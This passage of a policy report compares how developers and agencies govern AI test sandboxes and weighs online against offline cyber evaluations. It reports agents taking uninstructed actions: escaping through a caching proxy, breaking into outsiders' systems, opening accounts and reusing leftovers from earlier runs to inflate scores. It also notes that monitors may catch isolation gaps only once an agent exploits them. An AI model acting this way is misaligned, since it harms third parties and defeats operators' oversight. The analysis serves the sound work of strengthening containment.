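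The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. If a tester discovers that a sandbox has been open to the internet for five months but no agent has misused it, no incident has occurred under this definition, and the practices on reporting would not clearly apply. Researchers would need reports of such near misses to estimate how often sandboxes are misconfigured.

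NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November 2, announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's planned work includes updating its general guidelines on incident response and clarifying how developers, deployers and users share responsibility. The bulletin doesn't list outside testers as a separate group, although the failures in Irregular's environments arose between a tester and its customers.

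Australia's guidance deals more directly with test environments. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on November 12, 2026. It covers tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests in which testers have reduced or disabled the model's safeguards. The directorate wrote the guidance mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, and warns them not to rely solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

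Two of the directorate's key actions would help a sandbox fail closed. The first is to test emergency shutdown procedures, so that operators know they can isolate a system when they need to. This matters because an automatic stop can fail, as one did in OpenAI's September incident. The second is to use short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. The credential that the test software uses to call the model would work like the permits described earlier if operators made it short-lived and renewed it only after a successful check. The directorate doesn't list that arrangement among its key actions.

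### How the requirements compare

The table compares the main requirements and commitments in each case.

| | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI | NIST, NSA and CISA | Australian Signals Directorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Commitment requested from partners | Own commitment | Own measures | Voluntary | Guidance |
| Verification before a run | Configuration check and escape trial before each evaluation | New designs for evaluations and environments | Attacks on the defences by its own models | Tests of controls before use, and of containment after an incident | Analysis of how agents could misuse their access |
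| Verification during a run | Monitoring of reasoning, actions and network activity | Real-time monitoring | Automated monitoring in several stages | Monitoring, with validation of the monitors | Monitoring and human oversight |
| Who verifies | The tester | AISI, with government support for its reforms | OpenAI | The organisation, ideally with outside auditors | The organisation, under its senior leaders |
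| Disconnection | The monitor ends a run that leaves its scope | Not among the three changes | Staff pause after a serious alert unless it proves false | Shutdown policies | Tested shutdown and revocable credentials |
| Attestation | Not required | Not among the three changes | Not among the main measures | Not among the ten practices | Not among the key actions |
| Disclosure of incidents | No rule for testers | Not among the three changes, but AISI published its own incident | Part of its November safety overview | Affected parties, the government and the public | Incident response planning |

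Anthropic's practices come closest to being binding, because the company can withhold its models from a tester that rejects those practices. AISI and OpenAI could relax their own measures without breaking an enforceable promise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, presents incident response and disclosure as part of the company's approach to safety, which is also self-imposed.

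The row on verification during a run lists a lot of monitoring but no regular test of the isolation. Most monitors watch what the agent does, so they may detect an opening only when the agent tries to use it, whereas a prober could find it earlier.

Anthropic's escape trial, OpenAI's attacks on its own defences and Australia's shutdown tests produce evidence of whether a control works under realistic conditions. But an operator can complete all of these tests before a run, in which case they would not detect a setting that changes during it. The American advice to validate monitors could be read more broadly, to include regular tests during a run.

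### Whether cyber tests need the internet

Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their tests offline by default. Not everyone agrees with this response. CyberScoop reports that before July, internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests because the institute wanted its agents to have the tools a real attacker would have.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Insurance Journal that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", which for some models may require controlled access to the internet. If an offline test underestimates what a model can do, its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. In late August, Irregular was working with others in the industry on new testing standards.

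Federico Charosky, the founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks it is too late to go back, because models are already being tested on the internet "intentionally or not". This is a weak argument for connecting more sandboxes to the internet, because an accident that has happened several times is a reason to prevent another.

Security firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that dangerous software can't harm outsiders. Some experts want AI developers to isolate their tests more strictly. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that it was "entirely unnecessary" for OpenAI's sandboxed agents to have access to a caching proxy, the kind of component they escaped through in July. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, warns that there may be victims nobody knows about. An operator can accept a risk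 to its own systems, but the owners of the systems that Anthropic's models broke into never agreed to take part in a test.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a given test needs from the internet. In an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, the target is simulated and the agent mainly needs software and documentation, which a tester can supply in advance through an offline package mirror and a stored copy of the web. The argument for live access is much stronger when the test is meant to measure a whole attack, which may involve opening accounts, renting servers and deceiving people. A sealed sandbox would have revealed Mythos 5's ability to get a PyPI account only if somebody had built convincing imitations of all the services it used, and a capable model might still recognise them as fake.

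Internet access can also raise an agent's score without making it better at hacking. The agent may find a published solution to the exercise, or use something an earlier agent left behind, as happened with the accounts in AISI's tests. So although offline tests can understate a model's ability, online tests can overstate it.

Neither side appears to have published figures on how much the results change. The obvious experiment would give the same tasks to the same model with and without live access. If the success rates were p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would be about

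n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 45 and 55 percent, n is about 390. Organisations that run thousands of simulations per assessment can manage that many runs, although they would need more if the runs repeated only a few tasks.

The risk to outsiders is the bigger obstacle. At the rate AISI found in July, the online half of the experiment would produce about 32 more runs with unsanctioned actions. Better monitoring and clearer prompts should lower that number, but AISI does not appear to have published a rate for its new set-up. Testers could begin with a safer experiment, comparing an empty offline sandbox with one that contains a stored copy of the web and a full package mirror. Much higher scores in the second would show how much of the benefit of internet access comes from tools and documentation, which testers can provide offline.
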